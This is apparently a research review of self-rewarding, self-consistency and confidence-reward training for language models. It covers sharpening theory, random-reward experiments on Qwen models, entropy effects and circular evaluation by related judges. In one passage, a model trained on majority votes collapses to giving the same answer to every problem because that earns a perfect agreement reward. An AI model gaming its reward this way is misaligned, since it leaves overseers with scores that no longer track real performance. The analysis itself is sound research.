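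The exponential decay also improves the bound less than it appears to. Because c applies to every round, including the start, the starting model gives its top answer a probability of at least c on every prompt. Its condition number therefore can't exceed 1/c. This means the second term is no larger than the first even after one round, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

For example, with n = 10,000, c = 0.1 and a starting condition number of 10, the first term stays at 3.16, while the second falls from 3.16 after one round to 0.55 after two and 0.10 after three. The starting model's own term fades quickly, but a very uncertain starting model also forces c to be small, which makes the permanent first term large.

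Measuring c only from the first trained model onwards would avoid this problem, but assuming a value for c would then limit every later condition number to at most 1/c, regardless of the start. Much of the recovery that the theorem is meant to explain would already be contained in its assumptions.

### Growing more certain of a wrong answer

The theorem does not refer to a correct answer. Its reward is the model's own log probability, so the model's most likely answer always gets the highest reward. In most self-rewarding experiments, the model is instead prompted to grade answers, and it can give its own most likely answer a low grade.

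With this reward, the exact update raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose β = 1, so the update squares each probability, and a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling brings the wrong answer's probability to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Condition number |
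|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| After round 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| After round 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| After round 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The model began unsure and is now almost certain, which is a success by the theorem's measure. But its chance of answering correctly has fallen from 40% to 4%, and further rounds would bring it closer to zero. The update can never put the right answer ahead, because raising probabilities to a power greater than one doesn't change their order.

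If the right answer had started at 0.6, the condition numbers would be the same, but accuracy would have risen from 60% to 96%. Over three rounds on many such questions, a model's average accuracy rises from 54% to 68% if the right answer starts ahead on 70% of them, but falls from 48% to 41% if it starts ahead on only 40%. The condition number is the same in both cases.

A smaller β makes this happen faster. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used with their prompted judge, the power would be 11 and the wrong answer would reach a probability of 0.99 in one round. The theorem requires an even smaller β when there are many samples.

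So the model's initial uncertainty fades over later rounds, but its initial choice of answer becomes permanent. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* comes close to acknowledging this when it says that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". As the example shows, the update amplifies a bias that makes the wrong answer most likely. The paper is therefore wrong to present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

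The theorem therefore doesn't predict that the 3B Llama model should have recovered. That model could have become more confident in every round while its answers got less safe, though Zhu and colleagues don't report its confidence. The theorem also can't describe how the 8B model went from 90% safe answers to 12%, because a reward based on the model's own probabilities can only strengthen its existing preferences. A prompted judge with bad enough grades can reverse those preferences, and a good one could correct a wrong first choice.

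### Starting broad or already collapsed

Self-consistency training is close to what the theorem describes. A model answers the same problem several times and gets a reward for answers that match the most common one, without grading any of them. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies how the result depends on whether the model starts with its probability spread over many answers or already collapsed onto one.

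They found that whether a weak start fades or grows worse depends on exploration, which is anything in the training that keeps the answers varied. With weak exploration, every model collapses onto one answer. With strong exploration, even a model that starts out collapsed ends up spreading over many answers. The starting model affects whether training ends in collapse only between these extremes, where a model that starts with varied answers can keep them and one that starts collapsed stays collapsed.

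In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another attempt gives the same one, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equal probability. The middle range then runs from an exploration strength of 1/n to n/(4(n − 1)), or from 0.10 to 0.28 for ten answers. If one answer leads with probability M, below one half, and the other answers are equally likely, preventing collapse takes a strength above

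$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten answers, this value is 0.18 when the leading answer starts at 0.2 and 0.27 when it starts at 0.4. Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training, before the model has settled on an answer.

The start still matters when exploration is weak and every model collapses, because it determines which answer the model settles on. Hwang and Hwang prove that in this simplest case, almost every start leads to whichever answer was most likely at the beginning. Exploration that treats all answers alike can prevent the collapse, but it can't move the right answer ahead of a wrong one. That takes a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as an outside check.

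These proofs treat each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every problem. When Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options, it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. On some questions, the leading letter changed during training. A real model may therefore lose its initial preference on a question, but if the new answer only carries over from other questions, it is no more likely to be right.

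They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that its most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without exploration, a single answer came to dominate on 66–79% of the problems where the model hadn't nearly settled on one at the start. The chance that one attempt was correct rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected if the model always gave its original most common answer. It solved 56.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 71.0% when training included a bonus for rare answers.

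With the bonus, the model's accuracy on a single attempt hardly improved, reaching only 36.5%. But more correct answers remained among its attempts than after ordinary training. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after ordinary training, compared with 60.3% before any of this training.

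## Where the improvement comes from

When Hwang and Hwang trained a small maths model to agree with itself, its accuracy rose mainly because it settled on the answers it already gave most often. Self-rewarding training could raise a model's scores in much the same way, without teaching it to solve anything new. There are four main explanations for the gains:

1. The seed data contains outside judgements, and the loop spreads them over many more examples.
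2. Pretraining and earlier tuning left the model with ability that it doesn't reliably show, and the loop brings it out. Researchers call this sharpening.
3. The answers become longer or better formatted, and evaluators reward that.
4. The loop creates ability that the model didn't have before.

| Source of the gain | What should affect its size | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | The number and quality of the seed judgements | An equal gain with no seed data |
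| Sharpening | How often the starting model already gives good answers | Success on problems that the starting model failed in a great many attempts |
| Length and format | The evaluator's preferences | A gain that remains after correcting for both |
| New ability | The number of rounds and how much the judge improves | An equal gain from labels that the starting model produced |

More than one of these can contribute to the same gain. Seed data matters for judging, since it accounted for 13.6 of the 16.6 points by which Llama 2 70B's judge accuracy rose. But it can't explain all of the improvement, because the same model made most of its first-round gain without any example gradings.

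### The sharpening argument

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question of why grading its own answers should help a model, since training only on its own output can't give it information it didn't already have.

One argument is that a model may be able to recognise the best answer and still have trouble finding it. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "No" it continues the same way nine times in ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the model picks the most likely word at each step, it starts with "Yes", even though its most likely answer starts with "No".

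A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known method is fast on every problem. When a model writes several answers and compares them, it uses extra computation to find an answer already implicit in its weights, so its judgments add a useful training signal but no new information. Training on that answer then lets the model produce it in one attempt.

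Huang, Block and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward, which is any score the model can calculate without outside feedback. A fully sharpened model would always give the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

A prompted judge's grade fits this definition, but the paper's guarantees are for a simpler score, the logarithm of the answer's probability.

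Sharpening helps only if the answers that a model scores highly also tend to be better, and the researchers tested this on seven models and six tasks. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It did better than choosing the most likely word at each step for some combinations and worse for others. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak at the task or because its most probable answers were too short to include any reasoning. Prompted judges usually have the opposite bias, towards long answers.

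### Good answers have to appear in the samples

How well sharpening works depends on how much probability the starting model gives to its own highest-scoring answer. For probability scores, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems, any method that learns from samples needs at least about

$$\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail, C is the starting model's condition number, and |Π| is the number of candidate models, as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. A starting model that gives its top answer a tenth of the probability needs ten times as many samples.

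A good answer can't win a comparison unless the model writes it. If a model gives a good answer 5% of the time, at least one appears among four attempts 19% of the time and among 50 attempts 92% of the time. For a model that gives a good answer only 0.1% of the time, those figures fall to 0.4% and 4.9%, so a better judge wouldn't help it much.

The paper proves one exception to this dependence on C. At least for some simple families of models, training can avoid it by deliberately exploring answers to which the model assigns low probability. The goal is still the answer that the starting model rates highest.

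Huang, Block and colleagues also trained models on the most probable of 50 answers. Compared with word-by-word decoding before training, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on a set of logic puzzles and 1.8% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained 8.9% (±5.6) on MATH. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%. Typical gains are probably smaller, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising without training and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

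### Random rewards

If a model already has the ability, perhaps the reward doesn't need to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which normally rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. They replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems, improved with every replacement reward.

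| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Across the ten models tested, the result depended on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards.

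Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions even though it could not run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its solutions. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have raised its score by about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

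Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points without any training when each answer started with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the same project, even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model gets a few worked examples in the prompt. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards might disappear in that comparison.

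*Spurious Rewards* attributes the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from changing a word's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 in one update, but a word at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Clipping therefore restricts rare choices more than common ones, and can strengthen habits that the model already has. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others declined, depending on chance.

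### Memorised answers

Other researchers think Qwen had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included benchmark questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers, and proposes which layers of the network are involved. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion assumes much of what the paper sets out to show, since a switch to Python or a better format could also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

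*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) states that its training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is some evidence that the training questions weren't contaminated, but it doesn't rule out that the model memorised test questions.

The results on newer questions are consistent with memorisation but don't prove it. On the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

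In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This supports the view that training sharpens existing abilities rather than adding new ones, though this sharpening may only mean that the model uses Python more often or recalls an answer.

Prompted grades may still be useful. DPO has no clipping rule, and random labels in its preference pairs should roughly cancel out. But a large gain alone doesn't show that a judge's labels were informative. A control would run the same loop with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. Any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the grades. Yuan and colleagues report no such run for Llama 2 70B.

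### Rewarding confidence

A model's confidence contains more information than a random number, but it still comes entirely from the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, used three measures of confidence as rewards. One is the average log probability of the words in an answer:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The other two measure how strongly the model prefers some next words over others. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that all three lower the model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next word. Entropy is 0.69 if two words are equally likely, and 0.33 if one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%.

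Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The base models generally improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below where they started. A breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 500 test problems shows that the early improvement was mostly in format.

| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
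|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers are probably swapped.

A test that accepts only the required format would show 28 more correct answers after 20 steps, although the model solved two fewer problems. This is the clearest case here of a gain from format alone.

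Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became less common during training. In Qwen2.5-3B's answers, their share fell from 0.7% to 0.3% in 40 steps. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving, which they attribute to its greater knowledge of maths. But that model family also improves when trained with random rewards, so its gains are weak evidence on whether confidence is a good guide to correctness.

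### Why instruction-tuned models gained less

Instruction-tuned models gained little from confidence rewards, and some got worse. The researchers think this happened because instruction tuning had already lowered the models' entropy. To test this, they blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version, then trained each blend.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Entropy before training | Result of training |
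|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 5% | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 10% | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 15% | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 20% | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 100% | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The results match the prediction, but besides changing entropy, blending probably improves the model's formatting, which leaves less for training to fix. The gain disappears between 15% and 20%, where entropy falls by only 0.053, so entropy may not be the main cause.

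Huang, Block and colleagues also improved instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral-7B by training them on high-probability answers. They used supervised training on the best of 50 answers instead of reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But their gains suggest that a model can sometimes still improve by learning from its own confidence after instruction tuning.

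The *No Free Lunch* result also does not carry over to prompted judging. A confidence reward favours whatever the model generated with high confidence, including mistakes, whereas a prompted judge can give those mistakes a low grade. Instruction tuning tends to make a model more certain, which leaves less room for confidence rewards to work. But it also makes the model a better judge, which is probably one reason Llama-3-8B-Instruct could improve by training on its own prompted grades.

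The two kinds of reward have also been tested on different tasks. Confidence rewards failed to improve tuned models on maths problems with definite answers, while prompted judging has mostly improved the presentation of answers to open-ended requests. A single study using both kinds of reward on the same base and tuned models would be far more informative than comparing results across papers.

### Majority votes and fixed labels

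If the loop creates new ability, updating the labels as the model improves should help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared updated and fixed labels in self-consistency training, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, with 32 answers to each problem, and tested it on three other sets.

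The model's average accuracy peaked at about twice the starting model's. On two of the training sets, this peak roughly matched the results of training with correct answers. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training with correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy began to collapse. It had learned to give the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns a perfect reward because the answers always agree with each other.

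The researchers then used the starting model's most common answers as fixed labels. The model did about as well as with updated labels, and training was more stable. Shao and colleagues had also used fixed labels from the starting model to gain 27.1 points with majority votes. So in these experiments, most of the useful signal was available before training began, as sharpening predicts. But both experiments used a model that improves even with random rewards, and updating may help a majority vote less than it would help a prompted judge.

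As with Llama 2 70B, outside help can also guide the choice of when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues show that holding back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with correct answers, is enough to stop training near peak performance.

### Could the loop create new ability?

The case that self-rewarding training can create new ability is stronger than these results might suggest. The sharpening theorems mostly describe what can be gained from a fixed starting model, but each round of a self-rewarding loop draws answers from a new model. Suppose practice on easy problems raises the chance of solving a harder one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. The judge will then sometimes have a right answer to choose, and the next round can make right answers common. Over several rounds, the model could learn to solve problems that were far too hard for the starting model.

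In an encouraging result, Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, and its accuracy on separate tests came close to what it reached when trained on the full set with correct answers. Agreement among the model's own answers was enough to identify the easy problems without correct answers. This fits the idea that easy problems can teach skills that carry over to harder ones, but it doesn't show that the model learned to solve anything it couldn't already solve occasionally.

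Song and colleagues also saw no sign in their experiments that practice on simpler tasks helped with harder ones. When they repeated self-improvement on the same model, the generation-verification gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and the model's answers became less varied. The gap closed at a similar rate for weaker and stronger models.

A direct test would begin with problems that the starting model fails in, say, 1,000 attempts each. If the model never solves a problem in 1,000 attempts, its chance of solving it in any one attempt is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The researchers would then run the loop and see whether the new model solved any of these problems reliably. They would also need to do a control run with random labels and check the reasoning as well as the final answers. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor the researchers who ran the later Llama and Mistral experiments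 report such a test.

The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for correct answers. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, found that RLVR made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but no more likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. If training with correct rewards doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve, training with the model's own grades probably won't either.

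However, counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can overstate the starting model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts, without being able to solve it. Also, if a model goes from finding a valid solution once in 1,000 attempts to finding one in half of them, most users would call that a new ability, even if a theorist would call it sharpening.

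Correct rewards seem to lead to further learning. With them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first used more Python, as it did with random rewards, but later used less as its solutions without code improved. Shao and colleagues think it was learning something real at that stage. But that run had an outside source of correct answers, which a self-rewarding loop lacks.

### Evaluating with a related judge

Researchers usually use another language model to measure improvement on open-ended requests. If this evaluator shares the preferences of the judge that labelled the training data, the test is partly circular, because training moves the answers towards what the judge prefers and the evaluator then gives them higher scores.

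Suppose a judge's grade is the sum of an answer's quality and how confident it sounds, and that these vary independently and by the same amount. Choosing answers with high grades will, on average, raise both equally. If an evaluator grades answers the same way, its scores will rise by the full amount, but only half of that increase will come from better quality.

Seed data can link the judge to the evaluator. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Wang, Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 models supplied both the seed judgements and the final scores. Even judges from different companies may have similar preferences if they were trained on similar data. This can happen even if the evaluator does not recognise or favour related models.

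*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or falls. In the majority-vote experiment, an extreme example, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped just as its accuracy collapsed, so using that reward to choose the best model would have meant choosing the collapsed one.

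An answer key avoids this problem for maths if the model hasn't memorised the answers. For open-ended requests, controlling for answer length isn't enough, and blind comparisons by people outside the project would be better. An easier check is to score the same answers with evaluators from several model families. If the gain appears only with evaluators closely related to the judge, it probably mostly reflects a preference they share with the judge.
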